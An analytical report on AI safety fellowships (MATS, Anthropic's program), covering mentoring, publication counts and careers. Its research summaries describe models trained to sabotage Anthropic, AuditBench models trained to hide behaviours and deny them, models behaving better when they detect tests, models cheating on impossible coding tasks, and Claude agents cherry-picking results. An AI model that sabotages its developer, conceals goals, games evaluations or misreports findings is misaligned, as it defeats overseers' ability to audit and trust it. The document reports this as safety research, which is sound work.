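MATS's retrospective on that 2024 extension shows why so many people want one. After ten weeks, fellows generally felt they had just built momentum and were far from having publishable results. After four more months, about 75% had published something, including blog posts and code. The retrospective is inconsistent about how many had a conference paper. It gives the share as 57% of the whole cohort in one place and 57% of those who published in another, which would be only about 43% of the cohort. Its surveys had 16 and 18 respondents, about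 half the cohort, so all these figures are approximate.

Mentors usually have less contact with fellows during an extension, and fellows found research managers more useful then than in the main program. Before endorsing an extension, the mentor should ask whether there is a question that several more months would answer, and whether the fellow can pursue it with less help. If either answer is no, the mentor can still help the fellow write up a smaller result. The mentor also needs time to supervise the extension. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in mid-2025 that he had around 16 fellows, twice his usual intake, because he isn't very good at getting people to move on.

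The programs also do not appear to have a public rule for who finishes the paper if there is no extension. The first author usually has the strongest reason to finish it, but may already have started another job and will no longer have the program's stipend or computing budget. MATS says that fellows in the Anthropic Stream frequently receive funding and further mentoring to complete their projects. Anthropic's own fellowship can also be extended, while OpenAI doesn't mention extensions in its announcement.

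Two weeks before the end, the team should agree on who will submit the paper, who will answer the conference's reviewers some months later, and who will look after the code. They should also set a date after which the others may finish the paper without an author who has stopped replying, though that author should still be credited for the work they did.

### How supervision fails

Fellows in the 2023-24 cohort rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, so the complaints that Rocket and colleagues quote come from a minority. The complaints are still useful because they show how fellows experience problems.

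Some fellows had too little contact with their mentors. One who worked remotely met their mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week in the last two or three weeks, mostly to report progress, and got almost no help on Slack. Another had an encouraging mentor who knew the project only in outline. That fellow enjoyed the freedom but relied on another fellow and the research manager for detailed advice. It is a warning sign when a mentor hears updates at several meetings in a row and changes nothing. Longer meetings may not help if the mentor doesn't know the details. Daily written updates would help if the mentor reads them. A fellow who called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS had a mentor who read daily updates and sent new ideas several times a week.

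A mentor and a fellow can also have different expectations without noticing. One fellow had two mentors. The first wanted code and no discussion of the larger questions, which the fellow realized too late. The second left the direction so open that the fellow felt mostly alone. In such cases the fellow keeps raising questions that the mentor considers settled, or waits for instructions that never come. The half page of written expectations should prevent most of these misunderstandings. If it doesn't, the research manager can ask the mentor and the fellow separately in week two what they think the fellow's job is.

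A model launch or other urgent lab work can leave a mentor with little time for a fellow. In the published comments, one fellow described the mentor's time as extremely valuable and wished there had been more of it, though nobody gave lab work as the cause. Canceled meetings and slower replies are the obvious signs. A research manager can take over deadlines and reports but can't always make scientific decisions, so a co-mentor who knows the project from the start and has authority to make those decisions is better protection. Some co-mentors in the Anthropic Stream are as involved as the primary mentor. If the mentor will be away for more than two weeks of a 12-week program, the co-mentor should formally take charge.

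Repeated changes of topic are harder to recognize, because each one can seem sensible. The fellow brings promising first results every week, but never a second set on the same question. Rocket and colleagues suspected that this had hurt the summer 2023 cohort, in which more fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the program than at the beginning. In the winter cohort that number fell, and Rocket and colleagues suggested that those fellows had concentrated on publishable projects instead of changing topic repeatedly. A mentor can allow one change freely, then ask for a written reason and a new completion date before agreeing to another.

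The most serious failure may be a result that nobody has checked. Nanda says he often doesn't read his fellows' code and just hopes it isn't full of bugs. This is understandable when he has so many fellows, but AI agents make it riskier. A former MATS participant complains in *The serious people are in War Mode* (2026) that Claude cherry-picked results, dismissed negative evidence as noise and missed fairly simple flaws in experiments. The participant realized only late in the program that this was a consistent problem.

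Mentors should worry when every result supports the hypothesis, or when a fellow can't explain a number without asking the agent that produced it. Before anyone drafts the paper, a second person should reproduce the main result from the raw data. Fellows who work in pairs can do this for each other's experiments. The mentor can spend ten minutes of the next meeting looking at 20 randomly chosen examples. Nanda also recommends giving one model's answer to a model from another company and telling it that the answer contains flaws. The second model may well invent some, but dismissing a false alarm is much less work than retracting a paper.

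## How much published lab safety research comes from these collaborations

Between January and May 2026, fellows contributed to at least three quarters of the research posts on the Anthropic alignment team's blog and led at least half. These shares cover only one team at one lab, and they depend on what counts as a contribution.

Three posts from those months show how much the count depends on the definition. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an AI agent that repairs safety failures, such as sycophancy, in other models. Zhang, the first author, was an Anthropic fellow. Wen and colleagues did only part of their work on automated researchers through the fellowship. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) credits no fellowship, but Alex Cloud, a co-author, had worked on subliminal learning as a fellow the year before.

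Fellows account for one of the three papers if a paper counts only when it identifies its first author as a fellow, two if any credit to a fellowship is enough, and all three if later work by former fellows also counts.

The most important measure of the programs is the share of papers that would not exist without them, and no one can work that out from author lists. A mentor who pitches an experiment to fellows might have run it anyway a few months later. Some fellows might have done alignment research without the program, though presumably most of them would have worked on a different question. Author lists can also leave out fellows' indirect contributions to employees' papers. For example, Treutlein and colleagues ran their audit with an internal version of Petri, a tool that came out of the fellowship.

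### Anthropic's blog from January to May 2026

Anthropic's descriptions of the fellowship include the proportion of fellows who publish, but not the proportion of its research that involves fellows. Counting posts on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* gives a partial answer. The blog lists 16 research posts for the first five months of 2026, and each counts once, whatever its length. A post counts as program work if the post, its paper or Anthropic's description of the fellowship credits the Anthropic Fellows Program or MATS. It counts as fellow-led if a first or joint first author is listed under one of those programs, or has a footnote saying that they did the work there.

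| What counts | Posts | Share of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A first or joint first author was identifiably a fellow | 8 | 50% |
| A fellowship gets credit for at least part of the work | 12 | 75% |
| As above, or an author had recently been a fellow on another paper | 13 | 81% |
| As above, or an author had ever been an Anthropic fellow | 15 | 94% |

Four posts do not credit a fellowship. One is the audit by Treutlein and colleagues. Another is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Minh Le, who worked with Cloud on the subliminal learning project. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists no affiliations on the blog, but one co-author, Abhay Sheshadri, had appeared as a fellow on another paper about two months earlier. Only *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) seems to have had no current or former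 fellow as an author.

The 50% figure for fellow-led posts is a minimum. Four other posts credit a fellowship without making clear whether a fellow led the work: the post by Wen and colleagues, an update to Petri, and two posts from May, on SLEIGHT-Bench and model spec midtraining, which Anthropic includes in its list of fellows' published work. The post by Wen and colleagues has two joint first authors, at least one of whom was almost certainly a fellow, because the other three authors were Anthropic researchers. Counting that post brings the total to nine. If fellows also led the other three and the work on introspection adapters, the total would be 13, or 81%.

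The count stops at the end of May, and the blog lists three more posts for June and July. Program work would make up 12 of the 19 posts over the seven months (63%) if fellows contributed to none of those three, and 15 of 19 (79%) if they contributed to all of them. Shares over shorter periods can be very misleading, since fellows led all five posts in March but neither of the two in January, as far as the credits show.

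Fellows also share the work on the papers they lead. Seven of the eight fellow-led posts, or the papers behind them, list their lead authors under a fellowship and give affiliations for everyone else. Of the 38 author places on those seven, 19 belong to people from Anthropic's fellowship or MATS, though one or two of them may be program staff. Most of the other places belong to Anthropic researchers. Fabien Roger is an author of three of the eight fellow-led posts, so the share of posts led by fellows could fall noticeably if a few active mentors stopped taking fellows. Henry Sleight of Constellation is an author of four, which suggests that a host organization can contribute more than desks and payroll.

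Outside collaborators had already contributed to more than half of the earlier work that Anthropic chose as examples when it announced the fellowship, so the fellowship did not cause a sudden change.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

We can't assume the Anthropic figures hold for the other two labs. OpenAI's first fellows started only in September, so its fellowship contributed nothing to what the company published in the first half of the year. Outsiders could still have contributed through MATS, Astra or private arrangements. To find them, someone would have to go through OpenAI's safety papers and check where each author was working during the research.

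The fellows' share is unknown for both labs, and it is even harder to estimate for Google DeepMind because its researchers mentor mainly through other organizations. A fellow in one of its MATS streams may publish under the names of MATS and a university, with the mentor as the only author from the lab, and the paper might never appear on a Google DeepMind page. Counting only what the company posts would therefore understate the share. A count of every paper with a Google DeepMind co-author would include ordinary academic collaborations.

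### Where the Anthropic count may be wrong

Affiliations are the weakest part of the evidence because many fellows take jobs at the lab before their papers appear. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) lists Anthropic email addresses for its two lead authors, and only a footnote explains that the work was part of the Anthropic and MATS programs. Without that footnote, the paper would look like employees' research, and the count of fellow-led posts would drop to seven.

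Even two posts from the same month can give different affiliations for the same person. In March 2026, *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) listed Allison Qi in both fellowship programs, while *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) listed her at Anthropic. Qi probably changed jobs between doing one project and finishing the other, so each label could be right for the work it describes.

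Blog credits can be incomplete too. Sheshadri's post on AuditBench, a set of models with hidden bad behaviors, lists eight authors and no affiliations. The paper, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), lists 11 authors, with the first author and four others in Anthropic's fellowship and another under MATS. The blog post alone doesn't show that fellows led the project.

Publication also lags behind the research. In the summer of 2025, two fellows in Anthropic's first cohort, Alexander Hägele and Aryo Pradipta Gema, studied whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Their paper, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026), did not appear on the blog until February. The share for early 2026 therefore partly reflects the smaller cohorts of 2025.

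The more serious problem is that the count leaves out unpublished work. Anthropic's researchers audit models before release, build monitoring systems and investigate incidents, and much of this never becomes a blog post. If the alignment team also completed 16 unpublished projects without fellows in the same five months, the program's share of the work would fall from 12 of 16 to 12 of 32, or 38%. Nobody outside the company knows how many such projects there were, but there were surely some.

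Fellows' projects are meant for publication from the start, as Anthropic tells applicants. An employee who spends four months improving a monitor may do more for safety than a fellow who spends the same time on a benchmark, but only the benchmark will count as published research. Fellows' high share of publications is therefore good evidence that they write much of what the team publishes, but poor evidence that they do most of its research.

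The blog also doesn't represent all of Anthropic's safety work. The interpretability team publishes elsewhere, and the index omits some of the fellows' best-known work, including the open-source tools for tracing a model's internal steps and the study of smart contracts. The alignment team set up the blog partly for research notes and early findings that it didn't think warranted a full publication, so a short note counts as much as a major paper.

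### How many fellows publish

The figure Anthropic has advertised most is that over 80% of fellows produced papers, but it now applies that figure to fewer fellows. The advertisement for the May and July 2026 cohorts applied it to "our previous cohorts", while a later version, which the University of Chicago posted for its students, applied it to only "one of our earlier cohorts". Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* identifies that cohort as the first. That pilot cohort was small, so the 80% may describe little more than a dozen fellows.

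Anthropic's most recent figure is lower, with over 65% of the more than 200 participants since early 2025 reported to have published work from their fellowship. "Published work" sounds like a looser standard than "papers", which makes the drop more striking.

The lower publication rate may still be largely due to timing. If exactly 200 people had taken part and 65% had published, that would be 130 fellows. If 40 of the 200 were still working on their projects or waiting to release them, the rate among the rest would be 130 of 160, or 81%. With several cohorts a year and delays of six months or more, 40 is easily possible. But a program that has grown from about a dozen fellows to more than 200 may also have accepted weaker projects or left its mentors with less time for each fellow. Measuring each cohort's publication rate a year after it ended would show whether timing explains the difference.

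The number of fellows who have published is also much larger than the number of papers. AuditBench alone has at least five fellows as authors. The seven posts with clear affiliations list fellows as authors 19 times, or 2.7 times per post. At that rate, 130 fellows would have produced about 48 papers, or fewer if each had appeared on only one larger project.

These percentages don't measure how good the papers were or whether anyone used them. A program can also raise its publication rate by favoring projects that are likely to succeed or by adding fellows to each paper. A project's findings are a better guide to its value.

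### What some of the projects found

The subliminal learning project is known for its finding about owls, but Anthropic also reports the more worrying finding that misalignment spreads in the same way between models with a shared base. A student model can pick up a teacher's bad tendencies from data that seem unrelated to them, even after rigorous filtering. Developers often train models on text written by other models, and removing the visibly harmful examples may not be enough to stop this.

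Treutlein and colleagues suggest that they may have seen subliminal learning while training models to sabotage Anthropic. They told a model to commit sabotage, recorded its answers, and deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning before training on the rest. One of the resulting models, asked to complete a sentence about its next deployment, wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. This evidence is less convincing than the owl experiment because some of the training answers contained open sabotage, from which a model could have worked out the goal.

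The smart-contract study is mainly a warning about misuse. The fellows' agents found $4.6 million worth of flaws, from which Anthropic concluded that AI agents can now attack smart contracts profitably on their own.

#### Petri

Labs probably use Petri more than any of the fellows' other work. It tests how a model behaves in long, realistic conversations that would take people weeks to write and read. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation, such as an employee discovering fraud. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use. A "judge" model scores the finished conversation for deception, sycophancy, cooperation with harmful requests and other behavior.

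Anthropic credits both its own fellowship and MATS with developing Petri, a tool it has used in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used a version of Petri that was not yet public to build evaluations for Sonnet 4.5. The AuditBench paper lists Kai Fronsdal, first author of the original Petri work, as a fellow.

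The tool's main weakness is that models often realize they are being tested and may behave better because of it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies. Researchers rewrote the instructions to make the situations more believable, and they added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages before sending them. The rate at which Claude models remarked that they were being tested fell by a median of 21.7% with the new instructions alone, 37.2% with the filter alone, and 47.3% with both. These figures don't count models that suspected a test without mentioning it, so the true improvement could be smaller.

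The update also enlarged the set of situations to 181. Two auditors tested each model in every situation, and three judges scored each of the model's 362 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best among the models Anthropic tested in January 2026, while Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which situations the researchers included.

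One fellow, Connor Kissane, then worked on the realism problem with two Anthropic researchers. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy from. To measure the effect, they showed a judge model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was the test. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong half the time.

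Ordinary Petri audits fooled the judge in 4.6% of comparisons. With the real materials, the figure rose to 32.8%, averaged over 50 coding audits in which the tested model faced an impossible task and could cheat. Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly when the audits looked more real. That is mildly reassuring about earlier audits, but the researchers tested few models, and a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

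The method also did little for more dramatic situations. When the tested model learned that it would be shut down and could prevent this, the judge recognized almost every audit despite the real materials, because the plot itself revealed that it was a test. Rewriting the situation raised the success rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version brought it to 19.3%. Petri's users can now give its auditor real materials, so one fellow's project became part of a tool that Anthropic uses on its own models.

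Employees build on this work in studies that fellows would find hard to run, such as the audit by Treutlein and colleagues. The team trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic, using records of how its staff use Claude, and mixed them with two harmless versions. Their internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models had been trained for sabotage.

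Bowman identified all five correctly and put the chance that each of the three saboteurs was working against the company above 97%. The automated audit alone would have caught only one of them. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarizing thousands of conversations, so a person had to read the highest-scoring ones. The saboteurs made no effort to hide, so the test can't show whether an audit would catch one that did.

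#### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench in response to that last difficulty. They trained 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and gave each one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They instilled each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behavior, and then used two methods to teach the models not to confess, which makes four versions of each behavior.

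Sheshadri and colleagues found that training models against confession greatly reduced how often they confessed. Before this training, models that had learned from documents admitted their behavior in about 51% of answers to prompts designed to expose it, and models that had learned from conversations did so in about 9%. After the stronger of the two methods, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

The team then had an AI investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model and make ten guesses about what it was hiding. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator tried 13 sets of tools, with 16 attempts per model for each set, or 11,648 attempts in total. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which collects a wide range of the model's continuations of plain text.

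Tools that examine the model's internals did worse than expected. Some helped with the easier models, but one that pushes a model's internal activity toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Several tools also produced good evidence that the investigator didn't use, because it either went back to ordinary questions too soon or couldn't tell real clues from noise. Developers of auditing tools should therefore test them with the investigator that will use them, as well as checking whether the right answer appears in the output.

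The results depend heavily on how the researchers created the bad behavior. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents, but it lost most of its advantage on models trained on conversations once those models had gone through the stronger training against confession. A model that became deceptive during normal training might resemble neither group. Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the data and the investigator, so other researchers can test new tools on the same 56 models without repeating months of the fellows' work.

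## What fellows gain and what it costs them

A paper is the easiest gain for an outsider to check, but it is often published too late to help with a fellow's first job applications. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS's records, covers an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. Of the 30 respondents from the winter 2024-25 cohort and its extension, 22 had published something since the program. Of the 33 from summer 2025, who had only just finished or were still working, 12 had. Until they publish, fellows have to rely on new skills, contacts and a mentor's recommendation to find work.

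### Skills, contacts and references

Fellows in the winter 2023-24 cohort thought their breadth of knowledge had improved most, by 1.9 points out of 10. Rocket and colleagues report smaller gains for technical depth (1.5) and for research taste (1.35), the ability to judge which questions to pursue and when to drop them. These are fellows' own estimates, but the order is believable. In ten weeks, fellows can learn what other people are working on, but they often can't find out whether their own direction was a good one.

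The evidence on contacts is a little better, because fellows answered the same questions at the start and the end without seeing their earlier answers. The median fellow finished with five more professionals they could ask for advice and five more potential collaborators. Remote fellows reported smaller increases.

When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, 63% had met a research collaborator through the program and 15% had made no connection of the kinds it asked about. Seventy-two percent called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Someone who arranges a private project with a lab researcher has a mentor but no cohort, so they may miss much of the benefit.

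In the 2025 survey, 32 of the 123 respondents credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. According to the unsigned analysis, alumni named skills less often than contacts and credentials, but its table shows that they named skills most often.

A mentor at a lab can also help fellows directly. Dan Valentine, a former fellow who now works at Anthropic, recalls on MATS's website that Ethan Perez got the team access to more models and computing power and introduced them to future collaborators. Nina Panickssery worked with Evan Hubinger in the summer of 2023, then joined Anthropic and began mentoring fellows herself. MATS picked these testimonials, so they can't show how common such careers are.

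### Jobs at the host lab

A lab can calculate its conversion rate, the share of fellows it goes on to hire, by counting either job offers or fellows who start work. Anthropic has published both kinds of figure.

In its advertisements for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic told applicants for both safety and security fellowships that "over 40%" of fellows in previous cohorts had "received a full-time offer". 40% is also cited as the share of one cohort who joined the company full-time. That could also be true if nearly everyone accepted their offers, but the advertisements give only the share who received one.

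They also don't name the cohorts or give the number of fellows. Applications closed on January 12, 2026, less than a year after the first fellows were due to start, so few people could have finished by then. Anthropic had planned the pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. In a group that size, "over 40%" would be five to seven people, and one more offer would raise the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

By late 2026, Anthropic was reporting that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. If that covers all of the more than 200 participants since early 2025, Anthropic hired at least 70 fellows, though the number is smaller if current fellows don't count. This percentage can't be combined with the 40% who received offers to calculate an acceptance rate, because the two figures describe different sets of cohorts.

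A 35% hiring rate is high for a four-month program, but the fellowship didn't necessarily cause the hiring. Anthropic's selection already favors people who want to work there, so it might have hired some of them anyway. Most fellows don't join, and Anthropic guarantees no offers, so it makes sense for applicants to plan for that outcome. Anthropic says it has helped "many more" fellows into safety work elsewhere but doesn't give a number.

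OpenAI has no conversion rate yet because its first fellows are still at work. MATS does not appear to publish how many fellows join their own mentor's lab. The frontier-lab column in the unsigned analysis is too unreliable to use, since it reaches 100% for two groups of alumni and conflicts with the accompanying text. In winter 2023-24, mentors thought that 41% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get an offer from a lab's safety team, but this figure reflects opinions of the fellows' ability, not how many were hired.

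### Where MATS alumni work

The best-documented figure on MATS alumni comes from the 2024 survey of people who took part between winter 2021-22 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied (a 46% response rate), 78% were working on alignment. That includes 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing independent research, who could have had a generous grant or been living on savings.

Fifty-four percent of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, or about 25 people at most. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

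MATS has published two newer figures, one when it announced its summer 2026 program and one on its website, in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. *Where do AI safety fellows go* is an outside count based on the public profiles of people from nine fellowships.

| Figure | Date | What it counts | Sample | Response rate or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | Early to mid-2024 | Alumni working on alignment, including independently | 72 alumni of the first four programs | 46% |
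| About 80% | Announcement for summer 2026 | Alumni working directly in AI safety or security | Not stated; 446 fellows in total by then | Not stated |
| 75% | September 2026 | Alumni working in AI alignment, transparency and security | Not stated; 631 participants in total by then | Not stated |
| About 80% | Undated outside count | Alumni of nine fellowships still in AI safety | 647 profiles, 218 of them from MATS | A third to a half of alumni, by the author's estimate |

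The fall from 80% to 75% may mean nothing, since the wording changed and MATS gives no method for either figure.

The 72 people who answered the MATS survey were 46% of those asked, so MATS asked about 157 people. Of the respondents, 56 (78%) worked on alignment. The share among everyone asked could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably below 78%, because people who have done well are more likely to answer a survey from the program that helped them.

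The outside count doesn't solve this problem, because it includes only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn. One commenter pointed out that people who have left the field have less reason to list it. The author also decided quickly and subjectively who worked in AI safety, and calls the result directional. Several figures near 80% are less reassuring than they look, because the same kind of person is missing from each of them.

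### What fellows would have done otherwise

MATS and Anthropic choose people who already have good prospects and want to work on safety. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, so even a perfect survey of alumni would not measure what a program changed.

The winter 2023-24 cohort gives some idea of how many. At the start of the program, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely have been doing that winter if it didn't exist:

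| Alternative | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company, outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

One fellow said that without MATS they would have done the Astra fellowship or, failing that, a PhD. Another thought they would have become a research engineer at an AI lab but admitted that this might not have been realistic. Rocket and colleagues are inconsistent about whether fellows could choose several answers. If each fellow chose only one, 37% expected to do alignment research that winter even without MATS.

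Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, has said that without a fellowship, junior researchers apply for grants and move to a research hub, hoping a mentor will answer their emails. That fits some of these fellows, but about a third expected that they would otherwise be in an ordinary technology job or taking classes.

Their answers also cover a single winter, whereas the alumni figures cover careers. If the 37% would all have stayed in alignment, and a third of the others would have found another way in within two years, then 58% would have ended up in the field without MATS. If 78% did with it, the program's effect is 20 percentage points. If half of the others would have found a way in, the effect is about 10 points, and nobody knows which assumption is closer.

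A program can also help people who would have entered the field anyway, by making them faster or better. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Seventy-eight percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, but this figure is hard to use because "possibly" is so weak.

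A proper comparison would be between fellows and applicants who nearly got in. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list, according to the overview *MATS fellow selection*. MATS could ask both groups the same questions two years later. Even if everyone replied, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way, so MATS would have to combine several cohorts. The fellows would also have been slightly stronger candidates from the start, unless MATS filled the last places by lottery.

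Some people on the waiting list would join other programs, as yeedrag joined Astra after MATS rejected their application. The comparison would then show what MATS adds over the next-best fellowship, which is useful for someone choosing between two offers. Kidd has said that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than an internal one.

### Applying and being turned down

Applicants put in unpaid hours before they know whether they will get an offer. One applicant, yeedrag, spent about 60 hours applying to seven programs for 2025 and 2026 and received three offers. SPAR also rejected yeedrag at first because of a misunderstanding about how selection worked, but reversed the decision after the two mentors who had held interviews asked what had happened. Another program invited everyone to its second stage by mistake, then sent rejections an hour later.

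MATS told autumn 2026 applicants that applying takes one to two hours. That is about right for someone who fails the first screening, but yeedrag needed 22 hours to reach the end of an earlier round. Repeat applications are easier because Astra accepts MATS's coding score and references, and yeedrag found that polished answers to MATS's general questions could be reused almost everywhere.

Rejection can also drive people away from the field. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, written by someone who has received several rejection letters, describes the frustration of finishing every introductory course and then being told to take one. The post is favorable to MATS and Constellation. A colleague of the writer who reached MATS's third stage got long, personal feedback on their work test, much of it written by a language model. Constellation's letter explains what strong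 applicants had done, and the letter's lead author replied to the post to ask for further suggestions.

Of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, 569 (26%) had applied before, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, another page of the unsigned analysis. They did better than first-timers overall, but the gap was much smaller among those who reached the mentors. People who came close the first time are probably more likely to reapply, so the result is encouraging for them but is little evidence about anyone else.

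Getting into one selective program doesn't guarantee a place in the next. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* is by someone who finished a competitive fellowship for people not yet at university, expected to move on fairly easily, and got stuck. It blames entry programs for training almost everyone as a researcher when other kinds of work are more neglected. MATS's new track for founders and organizers partly addresses this.

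### Leaving a job or a degree

The lab fellowships and MATS expect full-time work, so most participants have to interrupt their studies or other work. Nearly half of the winter 2023-24 fellows were students. In the 2024 alumni survey, one respondent said that leaving for a project unrelated to their PhD had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor. A former machine-learning engineer thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.

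Programs can't do much about a supervisor's opinion or a missed promotion. A part-time program lets people find out whether they like the work while giving up less. yeedrag did SPAR online in the autumn of 2025 before accepting the full-time place at Astra.

Moving is easier to compensate for. MATS covers the main costs, and about half its fellows come from abroad. It prefers people to come in person but considers remote participation for exceptional candidates. Remote fellows may make fewer contacts, though.

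Living and working in the same place can also be tiring. In winter 2023-24, when many fellows did so on one campus in Berkeley, eight of 56 respondents said they had worked too much, and 44 were happy with the balance. One alumnus of an earlier cohort left feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community and became less involved. MATS employs a community manager fellows can talk to about conflicts, stress or loneliness, and it tries to keep these conversations separate from decisions about fellows' future in the program.

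### When the stipend ends

At the end of the winter 2023-24 program, fellows saw most obstacles to an alignment career as smaller than they had at the beginning, but they saw funding as a bigger obstacle. More than 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle. A stipend postpones the need to earn a living, and fellows who gave up a job may have only an unfinished paper to show for their work when the stipend ends.

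Some never find a stable position. One person in the 2024 survey had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to try again. The job market has not clearly improved since then, and Garg more recently spent months applying for jobs, mostly without success. MATS concluded from interviews in late 2025 that extremely selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out of the field, and that AI automation was raising the standard further. It proposed that programs give employers standardized evaluations from mentors and give fellows experience with production code.

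The main remedy is more time, and MATS now funds its extension itself. MATS reports in its retrospective on the 2024 extension that fellows were very happy overall, though some struggled with motivation and productivity once they had more independence.

Others take a second fellowship. In the outside count, 11% of alumni did so, as did 7% of MATS alumni. The author thinks this is inefficient, but a commenter compared it to a student doing several internships before graduating. The comparison is reasonable for a 22-year-old, but someone with a family may not be able to afford another few months of temporary work.

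### Depending on one mentor

A fellow who impresses a lab researcher gets an influential reference. In the summer 2026 selection, references from people at AI safety organizations were the most closely associated with success. But a fellow who gets on badly with the mentor may leave with a gap in their résumé and nobody to explain it.

This makes it risky for fellows to admit difficulties, and Rocket and colleagues add that mentors may evaluate fellows for outside funders. Because MATS provides research managers by default, fellows can ask them for help without weighing the effect on their reputation. But employers are unlikely to give a research manager's recommendation as much weight as a mentor's. Fellows can protect themselves better by working closely enough with a co-mentor or another senior collaborator for that person to serve as a second technical referee.

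The choice of mentor also limits the choice of topic. LASR Labs, a London program, admits people and puts them in teams before pairing them with a project. yeedrag disliked this system because an applicant with a clear agenda can't know whether any of the projects will suit them. The risk is lower at MATS, where applicants choose a stream in advance, and at Anthropic, where fellows choose among several pitches.

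Even a topic the fellow likes can take their career in a direction they didn't plan. One MATS alumnus said in 2024 that without the program they would probably not have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure the change was for the better. Before accepting, an applicant should ask whether they would still want to work on the subject a year later, because their paper, contacts and best reference will all be in that area.

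## What labs and the wider field gain and lose

Labs' best-documented gain from supervising fellows is in hiring. A fellow who works full-time for four months puts in almost 700 hours, and the mentor sees how they react when an experiment fails or a colleague disagrees, which an interview mostly can't show. In a comment on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that safety teams could hire people whose competence and commitment they had observed for up to six and a half months.

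Anthropic has come to depend on fellowships for research and recruitment. In a 2025 advertisement for someone to lead its own fellowship, it wrote that the fellowship and similar programs had recently led to a majority of the Alignment Science team's papers and new hires. This is better evidence of the fellowship's importance for recruitment than the share of fellows who join, which could be high even if most recruits came from elsewhere. But the advertisement gives no numbers. A team that hires this way may also miss good researchers who can't leave a permanent job for a temporary place. And mentors are not neutral judges of a fellow's work, since they often chose the fellow and share authorship of the paper.

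### What mentors reported

Mentoring can also produce research that a lab's staff have no time for. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who mentored in winter 2023-24, told MATS that the program had advanced important ideas that Garriga-Alonso had been too busy to pursue. Another mentor said that a project on benchmarking interpretability methods would not have happened otherwise.

If employees keep postponing a question, it may not matter much to them. But Anthropic tells applicants that fellows investigate some of its highest-priority safety questions, which is plausible if the company has more urgent questions than researchers. Before pitching a project, a mentor can check whether it matters by asking if anyone on the team would work differently if it succeeded.

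MATS asked that winter's mentors, many of them from outside the labs, how likely they were to recommend the program to other researchers, and their average answer was 8.2 out of 10. The survey's percentages are consistent with 19 respondents. One mentor answered 2, which Rocket and colleagues attributed to circumstances unrelated to the program's quality. Without that answer, the average would be about 8.5. Fellows unsurprisingly gave a higher average, 9.2, since mentors had given up research time to supervise them. The survey did not include researchers who had decided not to mentor.

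Mentors also estimated that their mentoring ability had improved by 18% on average, compared with a winter in which they had not mentored. It is unclear what an 18% improvement in ability means, so the figure shows little more than that mentors thought they had become somewhat better. One mentor planned to supervise two or three interns the next summer at CHAI, an AI safety research center at the University of California, Berkeley, and thought they might have felt ready for only one or two without MATS. They estimated that MATS had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months, and they valued this more than the research their fellows had produced.

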